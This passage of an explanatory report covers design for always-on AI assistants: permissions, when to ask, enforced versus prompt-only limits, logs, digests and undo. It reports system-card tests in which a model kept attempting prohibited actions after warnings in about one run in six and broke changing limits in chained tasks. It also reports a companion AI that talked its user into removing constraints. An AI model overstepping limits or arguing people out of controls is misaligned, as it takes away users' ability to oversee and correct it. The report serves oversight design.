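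Smart speakers are a closer precedent for records, since owners can often look up past recordings and mute the microphone. According to Feng and colleagues, a 2018 study by Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub found that people made little use of either. Some owners may not know the recordings exist, while others may know and not care, and a maker would need to respond differently to each group. In either case, the existence of a log is poor evidence that users know what is in it.

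That lesson should apply to assistants, although the logs differ. A speaker's history is mostly requests that its owner spoke aloud and may remember, whereas an assistant's run history can list messages, searches and edits that the user doesn't know about. This makes the run history more valuable to read, but users may also have less reason to open it, because they don't remember doing anything that would prompt them to check.

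Phones have accustomed people to apps that run in the background and to permissions that show what each app can access. Knowing that a weather app can access the phone's location explains much of what the app does, but knowing an assistant's permissions explains much less. In Reuters' test, access to notifications allowed Muse to read Signal messages, but nobody could have predicted from that permission that Muse would remind someone to answer her sister. A permission screen can partly answer the first awareness question, whether the assistant could act, but it gives users little information about what the assistant did and why.

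### What is measured, inferred and unknown

None of these studies both asked users of an always-on assistant all four awareness questions and checked their answers against a record of what the assistant had done. The table shows how fully the evidence answers each question.

| Question | Measured | Inferred from similar systems | Not measured in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it act while I am away? | Some chatbot users in 2025 thought memory ended with the chat, or weren't sure it existed | Some people who install a finished assistant don't know that it works between conversations | The share of dots, Muse or OpenClaw users who know |
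| What has it done? | 8 of 20 students reported surprise at a file that OpenClaw saved during their session | People miss more of what happens when they are away | How many of last week's background actions users can name |
| What caused it? | About 96% of ChatGPT memories in one sample, and 95% in another, had no detected request behind them | Users often can't trace a message back to an old remark | Whether users can separate what a trigger did from what memory added |
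| How do I stop it? | Smart-speaker owners made little use of mute buttons | Many users won't touch a control just because it exists | Whether users can find and disable the trigger behind a particular action |

A survey could fill in the first row, which makes it look like the easiest, but the wording of the questions can distort the answers. The survey form in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT users open their list of saved memories and count the rows before it asked, "Did you know that ChatGPT had this memory feature?" Everyone had seen the feature by then, which may have tempted some to answer yes. A person could also honestly answer yes without knowing any of the memories on the list.

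The people in these studies probably know more about what their assistants do than most users. Computer science students, people who post about OpenClaw on Reddit and people who build their own companions all have more technical experience than someone who downloads Muse because it is free. But the general public may also give an assistant fewer accounts and tasks, so there would be less activity for them to miss. Neither effect has been quantified yet.

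The lack of direct evidence matters because makers now expect users to supervise delegated work and step in for important decisions, instead of taking part in every stage. Wu and colleagues describe dots, Muse and similar agents as a shift towards this "human-on-the-loop" oversight.

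## Deciding what the assistant may do without asking

If users step in only for important decisions, someone has to decide beforehand which decisions those are. One permission setting for the whole assistant is too coarse, because a single scheduled run can open an invoice, save a note and cancel a contract. The user may not mind the assistant opening the invoice or saving the note, but will want to be asked before it cancels the contract.

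### Four choices for each kind of action

For each kind of action, a product can forbid it, ask the user each time, allow it under a standing permission, or allow it and report it afterwards. With the last option, the user has never agreed to the action.

| Choice | Can the user undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Effect on other people | Is the user there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | No | Large, or hard to estimate | Serious | The user should do it in person |
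| Ask each time | Only with difficulty | Noticeable | Somebody receives or loses something | The user can answer before it is too late |
| Standing permission | With some effort | Small, or capped in advance | The other person expects it | Often away, and the same request keeps coming up |
| Allow and report | Easily | Negligible | None | It makes little difference |

These considerations often conflict. A birthday message costs nothing, but nobody can unsend it, and the recipient never agreed to deal with an assistant. It seems safest to base the decision on the most worrying consideration, so the assistant should ask before sending the message.

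For the user with the gym membership, this would mean the assistant can save a note about the new fee and draft a cancellation letter without asking, as long as the user can find and delete both. It should ask before sending the letter.

New triggers also need separate permission. An hourly check on a parcel, for example, can run 8,760 times a year. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends telling a dot not to turn a one-time request into ongoing monitoring without asking.

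A user who is away can't answer a request or catch a mistake. A product could therefore let the assistant archive 200 newsletters while the user is watching, but require approval to do the same at 3 a.m. while the user is asleep. The product should treat no answer as a refusal.

A standing permission needs clear limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the job. It must then stay within them even if it thinks exceeding them would serve the user. In another example, the user has allowed the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of less than $5,000 without asking, but it still has to stop if there is a problem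 with the bank details.

These permissions are much narrower than "handle my travel" or "pay my bills". They name the task and cap the amount, and the trip also has a time limit. A cap alone isn't enough because, as Tom's Guide points out, someone who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker hasn't yet agreed to buy one.

Standing refusals also need some interpretation. In another example that Clubic relays, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check once and order it if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking. This is sensible, but it relies on the model recognising the rule's purpose, and a user who wanted a firm block wouldn't get one.

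### When it is worth asking

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* how a system might choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Feng and colleagues cite his paper for the principle that an interruption is justified only if its expected value exceeds its cost. A simplified version of the reasoning needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the user wants the action.
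- *B* is the benefit if they want it.
- *C* is the harm if they don't.
- *k* is the cost of asking, mainly the interruption.

Doing nothing has a value of 0. Asking the user always loses *k* and gains *B* only if the user says yes, so its average value is *pB* − *k*. Acting without asking gains *B* if the user wanted the action and loses *C* if they didn't, so its average value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

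Two rules follow:

- Asking beats doing nothing when *pB* is greater than *k*.
- Acting beats asking when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *k*.

The second rule leaves out the benefit *B* because the user gets it whether or not the assistant asks first. Asking then adds only protection against an unwanted action, so it is worth the interruption only if the expected harm is greater than *k*.

Suppose *k* is 0.5, and compare cancelling a gym membership with drafting a letter. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter.

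| Action | *B* | *C* | Do nothing if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the membership | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 and about 0.92 | about 0.92 |
| Draft the letter | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user wants to leave, it should draft the letter without asking, because drafting is worth 2.0 and asking first is worth 1.9. At the same 60%, cancelling without asking is worth −1.2 and asking first is worth 0.7. So the assistant should show the user the letter and ask once before sending it. The dot that prepared its tester's forgotten invoice and waited for approval worked the same way.

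An old remark such as "I should probably cancel the gym" would rarely justify a 92% chance that the user wants the membership cancelled. Even at 92%, about one cancellation in 12 would be unwanted.

### What the calculation leaves out

The two rules assume that the user answers immediately, reads each request carefully, and finds the hundredth request no more annoying than the first. None of these assumptions is safe when the assistant is running in the background. The table shows how the cancellation example changes when each assumption fails on its own, using invented figures for the size of each change.

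| What changes | Do nothing if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Repeated requests have tired the user, so *k* doubles to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The user approves half of all unwanted actions without reading | 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The answer comes so late that half the benefit is gone | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.79 | 0.79 |

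In each case, asking becomes less useful, so the assistant should act without asking at a lower level of confidence. This makes sense if the burden of asking is fixed, but a designer can often reduce it. If the assistant has worn its user out with trivial questions, it should stop asking them. If it instead cancelled memberships with less certainty, the user would also risk losing ones they wanted to keep.

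A wrong cancellation may also do more harm when the user is away, because nobody is there to notice it. If *C* doubles to 12 in the last row, the assistant's threshold for acting rises from 0.79 to about 0.88.

A designer who uses the calculation also has to count harm to other people in *C*. When an assistant emails a landlord, only the user can approve or reject the email. The value of *p* is another weak point, because it usually comes from the same model that proposes the action. An assistant that mistakes a passing remark for a firm wish will overestimate *p* and skip the question when it should have asked. The formulas are therefore more useful for setting a product's defaults than for letting a model calculate its own permissions during a run.

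### Enforced and instructed limits

If the designer decides that the assistant must ask before cancelling anything, they can write program code that blocks the cancellation until the user presses a button, which is an enforced limit. They can instead use the prompt to instruct the model to ask first. This is an instructed limit, and it works only if the model follows the instruction.

Besides interviewing people who built AI companions, Feng and colleagues examined the code and documents of twelve open-source projects, which they selected for variety from 93 eligible ones. Four were companions, four were assistants (including OpenClaw), one was meant to be both, and three were components for other systems. The researchers traced each mechanism to particular lines of code or text and recorded whether a rule was in the program or in a prompt. They did not run any of the systems.

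The projects differ in whether the model or code makes the final decision to message the user. In some, code can stop a message the model proposes. For example, Miru, a companion, checks whether the user has been active recently, and Sentient, an assistant, holds notifications during quiet hours. In GAIA, another assistant, the prompt tells a background run that started by mistake to stop without notifying the user, but no code enforces this.

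A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends messages by default. Its model has to output the marker NO_ACTION to stay silent. The program normally pushes anything else the model writes to the user's phone without review, so even "Nothing to report" would interrupt the user.

An unwanted message has a different cause in each design. With Miru or Sentient, the developer's checks didn't cover the situation. With GAIA, the model may not have followed its instructions, while dylan-heartbeat may be working as intended. The messages could look the same on the user's phone, so a reviewer needs to know which design a product uses before recommending a fix.

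OpenClaw combines both kinds of limit. Code decides whether its recurring check runs, but only an instruction keeps the model quiet when it finds nothing useful to do.

The projects differed just as much in what a user's refusal changes:

| System | After the user says no | What makes the refusal hold |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next invitation to play a mini-game comes later | Code, for a limited time |
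| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions become rarer and further apart | Code, after a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA (assistant) | The model is supposed not to repeat the offer | The prompt |
| Miru (companion) | The reply may become part of the model's record of the relationship | No fixed rule; the researchers found no code that shows the user this record |

If the user replies "Not now" to the gym paragraph, an assistant using N.E.K.O's approach would raise the subject again after a pause. Leon's model would have to classify the reply as a refusal or not, and it could get this wrong either way. In a design like Miru's, the reply might affect how the assistant treats the user in general without becoming a rule about gyms. Users who want the assistant not to bring up a subject again need a setting that stores their refusal as a rule they can see.

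GAIA's prompt also allows the assistant to act on its own only for reminders and tracked tasks, not for intentions that the user has merely mentioned. In the gym example, a model that followed this rule would not treat "I should probably" as a reason to cancel the membership. The rule is good, though it would be safer if it were enforced in code.

Since Feng and colleagues only read the code, their comparison doesn't show how often either kind of limit fails. A capable model might follow GAIA's instructions almost every time, and Sentient's quiet hours might have a bug. The projects are also open source and may not resemble Muse or Claude Duet, whose code outsiders can't inspect.

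The interviews suggest that users who set their own limits often rely on instructions to the model. When P9's companion mentioned her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise what it had written. It generally consulted her after that, but only under an informal agreement. P3 deleted much of her prompt after her companion told her the prompt was too controlling. A model can ignore an instructed limit, and it can also argue the user into removing it. Feng and colleagues recommend read-only modes, confirmation for individual actions and refusals that the program stores as rules. They also want products to show which behaviour is enforced, which is only instructed and which is a default.

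OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't enforce limits either, because it describes how the company wants its models to behave. Blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* notes that the October version changed the principle "Control and communicate side effects" so that users can explicitly override it. This may change little in practice, since users could already authorise a lot. But someone who tells their assistant to stop bothering them with details might switch off more than they intended.

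### Custom Rules and the check before a dot acts

Dots use both settings and a separate check. According to a statement quoted by Engadget, OpenAI gives every new dot rules about when it must check with its user. Users can change these through Custom Rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* explains that the rules determine which actions a dot can take independently, which need approval and which are blocked. This covers three of the four choices, but not whether the user hears about an independent action afterwards.

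Users can't override some limits. For example, a dot may never change a password. Southern reports that Custom Rules can't loosen the read-only restrictions on proactive research. He also notes that dots share app permissions with ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so a user can't use those permissions to give a dot less access than the rest of ChatGPT.

The word "blocked" doesn't necessarily mean that program code prevents the action. A reviewer can test this by blocking a harmless action, such as creating a calendar entry, and then giving the dot a strong reason to do it anyway. Typing a rule into a chat or a general instruction box is different from blocking an action. Tom's Guide warns that telling a dot to keep something private doesn't restrict its access.

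The checks on a purchase can depend on how the assistant pays. OpenAI says that users review and approve every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature available in the US. Wallet also requires biometric verification, such as a fingerprint, according to Tom's Guide. With the user's approval, a dot can also pay with a card the user has saved on a shop's website. A reviewer should test this method separately, because the biometric check may not apply to it.

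OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) advertises "a separate check before dots act", which the company calls auto-review. It checks actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model that powers dots, a second model examines the proposed action. If the second model classifies the action as unsafe, the system blocks it and instructs the dot not to try anything substantially similar.

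Auto-review is an enforced limit for the dot, which can't get an action through by concluding that the user would approve. But another model decides what to block by following written instructions, so auto-review can let through an action that a fixed rule such as "no cancellations without a button press" would have stopped. It can also recognise dangerous actions that nobody thought to put in a rule.

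OpenAI tested the reviewing model on records of work by its own employees' dots. For each of six risk categories, it had GPT-6 Astra edit 30 of these records so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the part of a message in which the user had permitted it. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer blocked ordinary work. It reports that the reviewer generally did well on the forbidden actions but somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised something, which is the category the gym cancellation would fall into.

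The system card contains several other results that bear on permissions. All of them come from OpenAI's tests of its own product:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Part of the way through a task, the user's permission or the scope of the task changes | The dot adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission |
| Misleading hints encourage the dot to act on weak evidence or without authority | No misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks |
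| Auto-review has blocked an action, and the model might look for a way around it | No completed prohibited actions |
| A warning prohibits an action, but no block is described | The model persisted in 15.0% to 17.4% of runs |
| A chain of seven related tasks with changing limits | Moderate violations in 8.6% of samples |
| A chain of twelve such tasks | Moderate violations in 19.7% of samples |

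The results for blocks and warnings fit the distinction between enforced and instructed limits, although the two tests used different situations, so they aren't directly comparable. The model didn't get around auto-review, but it kept trying after a warning in roughly one run in six.

The 17 successes out of 17 are encouraging for anyone who wants to withdraw a permission while a dot is working, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in six.

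The chained tasks most resemble the work of a long-running assistant. The user often didn't announce the changes, so the dot had to infer the new limits from records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe breaches. Moderate violations included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document, and OpenAI thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to these. If every task carried the same risk, the extra chances for a mistake in going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate to only about 14%. It rose to 19.7%, which suggests that dots mix up permissions more often as tasks accumulate, and a dot that works for months will have many more than twelve. Results on the longer chains improved when OpenAI gave the model an explicit budget for reasoning.

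### Approval fatigue

In December 2026, OpenAI said that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. The company published no figures with this claim.

An assistant that wakes every half hour and asks one question each time sends its user 48 requests a day. People may then start approving requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Prompts would still appear before every risky action but would no longer prevent many mistakes.

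It is harder to say how quickly users of personal assistants stop reading requests carefully. Shome and colleagues' participants complained of too much communication, and Pochampally and colleagues' students mainly wanted to be asked before the assistant sent an email. These findings support fewer requests about minor actions. But neither study measured whether people read the tenth request less carefully than the first, so designers can't tell from this evidence how many requests a day are too many.

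Much also depends on what OpenAI means by permission "already given". Asking again is a nuisance if the user told a dot an hour ago to send a particular letter, but approving one email to the gym in March probably doesn't cover another in September. Tom's Guide recommends an explicit rule that approving one message doesn't permit future ones. A reviewer can approve a single email, give the dot a reason to send a similar one a few days later, and see whether it asks again.

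The calculation also supports letting permissions expire. Right after the user agrees to cancel unused subscriptions, the assistant might be 95% sure that they want a particular one cancelled, which is above the 92% needed to act. Six months later it might be only 85% sure, and asking again would be worth the interruption.

Designers can reduce the number of requests without letting the assistant do more on its own. The assistant can finish its research and drafting first and ask once, just before the step that is hard to undo. It can put requests that aren't urgent into one daily list, provided that each has its own yes and no, since a button that approves everything would let users accept requests without considering them. It can also ask at a better moment, such as the end of breakfast rather than the middle of a meeting. Microsoft's guidelines for AI systems advise designers to time actions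 and interruptions according to the user's current task and surroundings.

The approval rate is a poor measure of whether users read the assistant's requests. A user who approves 98 of 100 may be reading every one and approving most because the assistant rarely suggests anything foolish, or may have stopped reading them. To tell the difference, a tester can insert a harmless request that the user ought to refuse, such as a draft addressed to the wrong person, and see whether the user notices.

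## Showing the user what was done and why

When an assistant can act without asking, users learn what it did only if the product shows them. Products do this in seven main ways, which the table lists in roughly the order users encounter them.

| Display | Awareness question it can answer | Attention it takes | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation when a task is created | Can it act while I am away? How do I stop it? | A few seconds, once | The user forgets it, or the product created the task itself |
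| List of planned runs | Can it act while I am away? How do I stop it? | An occasional visit | It leaves out some triggers |
| Live status | What has it done so far? How do I stop it? | As long as the user watches | The run is over before anyone looks |
| Immediate notice | What has it done? | An interruption each time | There are too many, or they come too late |
| Periodic digest | What has it done? | A minute or two a day | The user skims it, or it covers the news and not the assistant |
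| Full log | What has it done? What caused it? | None until the user opens it, then a lot | Nobody opens it |
| Explanation attached to a result | What caused it? | A glance | It is incomplete, and a silent run has no result to attach it to |

No display answers all four questions, so a product needs several.

### Before the run

ChatGPT confirms a new task with a tile in the conversation. Selecting the task's title opens a panel with more detail. In OpenAI's example reminder, "Mom's Birthday", the panel shows the stored prompt, a custom repeat setting and an end setting of "Never".

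The tile appears while the user is thinking about the task. It shows that ChatGPT will act later and puts the off switch beside that information. But it shows little about what the task will read. When the user asks about a parcel, ChatGPT's reply mentions the hourly Gmail check, but someone who finds the tile months later has to infer from the name "Package Delivery Watch" that the task searches their email. A better tile would show the account and the end date: "Searches Gmail every hour until a delivery email arrives, or until 30 September."

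Users can now also have tasks they didn't write. Since August, ChatGPT users have been able to share a task as a link. The recipient can review the task's title, instructions, schedule and original time zone before scheduling a copy. The link doesn't include the creator's name, so a recipient who comes across the task a year later may not remember where it came from.

The Scheduled page lists tasks and, according to Android Authority's reviewer, shows when each will next run. OpenAI says users can also review results there. The next run time is less helpful for some tasks. Free users choose a window such as "morning" instead of an exact time, and the next run of an event-triggered task can't be predicted because it depends on when somebody sends an email.

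The page is also easy to miss. In June the reviewer couldn't find it in ChatGPT's desktop apps, and in late November OpenAI was still telling desktop users to go to the website if the page didn't appear. Codex keeps its automations elsewhere, so a user whose Scheduled page is empty may still have automations scheduled.

### During the run

OpenAI extended the activity view in dots on 2 December 2026. Tapping the dot's profile now shows work in progress from ChatGPT, Slack and text messages together, so a user who assigned a job in Slack can check on it from their phone. The view also lists what the dot is watching in the background, which is especially useful because people easily forget what they asked an assistant to watch.

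According to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*, users can also follow a task's progress and stop or redirect it. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots, told reporters that OpenAI was giving users "transparency into what it's doing", including when it is being proactive. This is the company's claim about its own product. OpenAI describes a view of tasks and results, but not a record of the emails a dot read, the notes it used or the permission it relied on. A reviewer should check whether opening a task shows any of these details, and how far back the "recent results" go.

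Users can watch a dot work by opening the screen of its cloud computer at any time, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026) reports. They can follow a purchase on a shop's website page by page, but they may see much less when a dot reads Gmail through a plugin, since that work needn't appear on the screen.

Live views are also a poor way to find short runs. *Monitor running tasks*, from Cubeo AI, which makes agents for businesses, describes a typical live view. Each row shows the agent, the task or tool, its status and when it started. Finished tasks drop off the list, and users have to look for them under Recent Activity.

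Suppose an assistant runs a 30-second check every half hour. A user who opens a live view at a random moment would have a 1 in 60 chance of seeing a check in progress. At most other times, they would see an empty list and might conclude that the assistant does nothing.

### Notices and digests

ChatGPT users can choose push notifications, emails or both for their tasks. OpenAI tells users who want push notifications on a phone to create a task in the mobile app and grant permission when asked. A user who sets everything up on a laptop should therefore check that notifications reach their phone.

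A good notice can include its own explanation. Android Authority's reviewer asked ChatGPT for a grocery reminder that took the weather into account. On a clear morning it sent a simple reminder, but when storms were coming it added that high winds were expected. The reviewer could see why the message had changed without opening a log.

Timing is harder to get right. OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos said his dot warned him about a meeting three minutes before it began, according to Chaco Prensa. That was an early version, but when TechCrunch tested the released product, its warnings about calendar conflicts and deadlines also didn't always come in time.

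The assistant needs to tell the user what it has done while the user can still easily reverse it. If at 10:30 it moves a dentist's appointment and by noon the clinic has given the old slot to someone else, a notice at 6 p.m. comes too late to get the slot back. The notice also has to be discreet, because other people may see the phone. "I changed one calendar entry" is enough for a locked screen, and the assistant can show the name of the clinic once the user unlocks it.

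A digest interrupts the user once and can cover many runs. According to the news site Pulse 2.0, OpenAI withdrew its daily digest, Pulse, in June and suggested that users schedule a daily briefing instead, setting the time, format, length and topics themselves.

But these digests cover the user's day, with items such as news, weather and appointments. Someone could read one every morning without learning that the assistant had rewritten its memory overnight. To show what the assistant has done, a digest needs a separate section that program code compiles from the assistant's records. Asking for this section in the briefing's prompt isn't enough, because the model would have to write it from whatever happened to be in its context.

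Daily messages in one conversation also form a history, so Android Authority's reviewer could scroll back to see Tuesday's news. Dots likewise deliver scheduled results and proactive updates in the same conversation, according to Southern. This gives users one place to look, although each message would need a label showing whether it came from a schedule or the dot's own research. Runs that end without a message don't appear in the history.

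Morrison, Iqbal and Horvitz (2024), in *AI-Powered Reminders for Collaborative Tasks*, studied a Microsoft email digest that arrived each morning and listed promises and requests that software had found in the user's messages. They interviewed 11 Microsoft employees and analysed 45 responses to open-ended survey questions. One interviewee relied on the email every day to keep commitments to teammates. Horvitz credits it with reminding him of an invitation he had promised to consider and then forgotten, to submit a paper that went on to win an award.

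Both examples suggest that a digest can recover something its reader has lost track of. However, everyone in the study worked for the company that made the product. Morrison and colleagues studied how people fitted the reminders into their work. They did not compare digests with immediate notices, so designers can't learn from the study how many of an assistant's actions users would remember with either. Microsoft has since moved the reminders from the daily email to a feed that is always available. The feed interrupts people less, but they have to open it.

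### Memory sources and other explanations

A notice or digest could tell the user that the gym's fee has gone up without explaining why the assistant mentioned it. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a display called memory sources to give this kind of explanation. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* describes it as a control that shows "some of the context" ChatGPT used to personalise an answer.

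The sources appear below the answer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says these sources can include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email from a connected account. Users may be able to open a source and mark it as relevant or not. A complete list under the gym paragraph would contain the invoice and the note "Wants to cancel gym membership", so the user would no longer have to guess which sources the assistant used.

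The list of sources may well be incomplete, though. OpenAI warns that sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". It also says only that they "may appear", so an answer without sources could still have drawn on memory. For example, ChatGPT can add a remembered location or diet to a web search for restaurants. The user has no easy way to tell which restaurants would have come up without the remembered diet.

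ChatGPT's Memory Summary page can omit details that ChatGPT treats as less relevant or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. ChatGPT also leaves out the sources for its answers when a user shares a conversation through a link, so a more technical friend who is sent a puzzling answer this way wouldn't see the best clue to what caused it.

An incomplete explanation can do more harm than none. If the gym paragraph cited only the invoice, the user would unsubscribe from the gym's emails, as in the original example, but now with apparent confirmation from the product. A label such as "Some of what this is based on" would at least warn them that the list is incomplete.

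Memory sources also show only where information came from. Users need to know what started a background run too, for example "From your 7:00 briefing. Based on an invoice from your gym and a note saved on 12 March." A reviewer should test whether ChatGPT attaches sources to the results of scheduled tasks, and whether it includes the trigger.

Dots' memories were less visible to users at launch. Southern reported on 30 September that users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories. In December OpenAI announced a Privacy Center where users can see what dots can access and do and how OpenAI uses their information. It's worth checking whether users can now read the memories too, since a list of accounts a dot can read doesn't show what the dot recorded from them.

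Wren AI, whose agent answers questions about business data, takes nearly the opposite approach to ChatGPT's memory sources by showing users the agent's whole memory file, read-only and with line numbers. It promises "no hidden notes and no surprises". Users can check every current note, but they can't tell from the file alone which note affected which answer. The agent also removes old notes, so a note that affected last week's answer may be gone. A product could combine the two approaches by linking each answer to the notes the agent used and keeping old versions of those notes.

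### What a log entry should contain

A log should let users reconstruct a run when they have a question about it. Existing products record some of the information needed. Tavus' *How can I see what tasks are created and their status?* (2025) explains that its PAL assistants create a task whenever they do something in a connected Google app, such as sending an email or moving a calendar event. Users can open the task on Tavus' website to see its status, description and timing. These details show what happened and when, but not necessarily which earlier remark or permission led the assistant to act.

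In OpenAI's Computer History, Mac users can inspect and delete records of their own activity on a detailed timeline. A similar timeline of the assistant's activity would make a very good log.

It also matters whether users can keep a copy of their records. According to OpenAI, the data export for personal accounts doesn't include scheduled tasks, but Enterprise customers can get their employees' scheduled tasks through the Compliance API.

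For the briefing of 9 September, a useful entry might look like this, with invented details where the example didn't have them:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 September, 7:00 to 7:02 |
| Trigger | Set time: "Morning briefing", a daily task you created on 4 May |
| Permission relied on | Reading email and calendar: you connected both accounts on 4 May. Writing the briefing: your request of the same day. Saving notes: on by default; you have not been asked |
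| Sources read | 23 emails, including an invoice from your gym; today's calendar |
| Memory read | "Wants to cancel gym membership", saved by the assistant on 12 March after you wrote "I should probably cancel the gym" |
| Memory written | "Gym fee has gone up from $40 to $45" |
| Outside effect | None: the assistant sent, bought and changed nothing in your accounts |
| How to reverse it | Delete the new note. To stop the assistant bringing up the gym because of the old remark, delete the note of 12 March too |

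The permission field is the hardest to fill and probably the most valuable. It lets the designer tell an unauthorised action from a forgotten permission without relying on the user's memory. It also shows when the assistant had weak grounds for acting. If the assistant had cancelled the membership, the product would have had to write something like "None found" or "Inferred from a note", and a designer who saw this in a test would know that a limit was missing. Better still, the program could refuse to take an action with an outside effect when this field is empty.

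Program code should write the entry during the run, because a model asked afterwards can give a plausible account that doesn't match what happened. Code can record which emails the assistant opened and which notes the model received, but not which of them affected what the assistant did, so the entry should use "read" rather than "because of".

The assistant should not be able to edit the log. If the log is an ordinary file in a workspace where the assistant can change files, the assistant could delete it in a careless clean-up. The log should also link to emails instead of copying them, so that it doesn't keep the text of a private message after the user has deleted the original.

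Most users need to see only an action's outside effect and a short reason for it, with the complete entry one tap away. Reading all eight fields about a briefing every morning would be tedious.

### An attention budget for 48 runs a day

Suppose an assistant's heartbeat runs every half hour. Of the 48 runs in a day, 41 find nothing, six write something to memory, and one changes a calendar entry. The product could notify the user about every run, about none, or only about the calendar change, with the memory changes in an evening digest and the runs that found nothing in the log.

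To compare these options, assume that a notice takes a minute of the user's time, including the time to get back to what they were doing. A digest takes 30 seconds to open and 10 seconds per line to read. The sorted version has seven lines, one for each of the six memory changes and one that reads "41 checks found nothing". These figures are invented, but the differences between the options are large enough that the exact values don't matter much.

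| Policy | Notices a day | Time a day | What the user is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify all | 48 | 48 minutes | Everything at first, then very little once they stop reading |
| Notify none | 0 | 0 | Nothing until they miss the appointment or open the log |
| Sort | 1 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | The calendar change at once, the memory changes by evening |

Even if each notice took only 10 seconds to read, notifying the user about everything would take eight minutes and interrupt them 48 times. With a timer that runs day and night, 16 of these notices would arrive between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The important notice, about the calendar, would also be hard to find. A user who opens ten of the 48 at random has a 21% chance of seeing it. Sending everything can therefore leave the user almost as badly informed as sending nothing, while taking far more of their time and attention.

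Program code should sort background runs by what they did, which it can determine from the tools the assistant used. Anything that changes an outside account gets a notice, a change to memory goes into the digest, and a read-only check goes into the log. If the model does the sorting instead, the user will hear only about what it rates as important, which might not include a calendar change.

Some runs need to move up a level:

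- A check that failed can look like one that found nothing. If the assistant couldn't open the inbox because its login had expired, the user needs a notice, particularly if they are waiting for tickets to go on sale.
- Some memory changes affect what the assistant will do without asking. "User prefers short emails" can wait for the digest. "User doesn't want to be asked about cancellations" should get a notice at once, or require approval before the assistant saves it.
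- The first action of a new kind deserves a notice even if later ones don't. A user may not mind the assistant reading their bank transactions every week, but should hear about it the first time.

Other actions can move from separate notices to the digest. For example, if the assistant books the same exercise class every Monday and the user has never objected, a line in the digest is enough, as long as the assistant sends a separate notice when the price or time changes.

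The line about the quiet checks is worth keeping because it takes ten seconds and shows that the assistant is still working. If the total number of runs falls from 48 to 18, the assistant has missed 30 checks, or 15 hours' worth. The digest should point out the drop, because few people will remember yesterday's number.

Six memory changes a day add up to 42 a week, and users may soon start skimming them. The digest can group related changes and show the exact text of each, so that "Updated your preferences" becomes "Added: Always include bills in the morning briefing". Users can then quickly check whether a change is right without opening another screen.

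### If nobody reads the log

Evidence on smart speakers suggests that few users read logs, so adding one does little by itself to keep them informed. A log is still useful to someone who has just been surprised and wants to know why. The gym paragraph could link straight to its log entry, so the user wouldn't have to find the 7:00 run in a list of 48. Support staff and investigators need the same record, and its absence is one reason the causes of so many incidents with Muse remain unknown.

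Software can also check every entry, even if the user reads none. A program could alert the user when the assistant opens ten times as many emails as usual or uses an account it has never used before. This would catch unusual behaviour but not a mistake that the assistant makes every day.

A different approach is to hold the work back until the user accepts it. Replit, which makes software for building apps, sorts its agent's tasks into Drafts, Active, Ready and Done. The agent works on an isolated copy of the project, and the main version stays unchanged until the user decides what to include. If the user never opens the task board, the agent's work may be wasted.

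A personal assistant could treat some of its work the same way, leaving the letter to the gym as a draft or marking a proposed appointment as tentative in the calendar. ChatGPT tasks that pause when an action needs approval also fail safely if the user ignores them. None of this helps with reading, since an assistant can't un-read a private message after the user declines the result.

The assistant could hold every new memory note until the user approves it, but this would be tedious. The user in the example would have six decisions to make each day. Most people would probably stop making them, and the assistant would then learn nothing more. It seems more practical to hold only notes that give the assistant more freedom or that are based on text from a stranger.

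Designers can also put the information where the user already looks. Gmail has done this with its reminders, which Morrison and colleagues describe as orange text on the line of an email, such as "Received 5 days ago. Reply?" An assistant that moves an appointment could write "Moved from 3:00 by your assistant" on the calendar entry itself. The user would see the note when they checked their day, without having to remember that a log exists. A partner who shares the calendar would see it too. If the assistant deletes an appointment, there is no entry left to carry a note, so the user needs a separate notice.

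## Stopping tasks, correcting memory and undoing actions

A user who learns that the assistant has drafted a letter to their gym may want it to stop, but "stop" could mean any of five operations. Products put these operations on different screens, and doing one usually doesn't do the other four.

### Five operations that users mistake for one

| Operation | What it ends | What it leaves untouched |
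|---|---|---|
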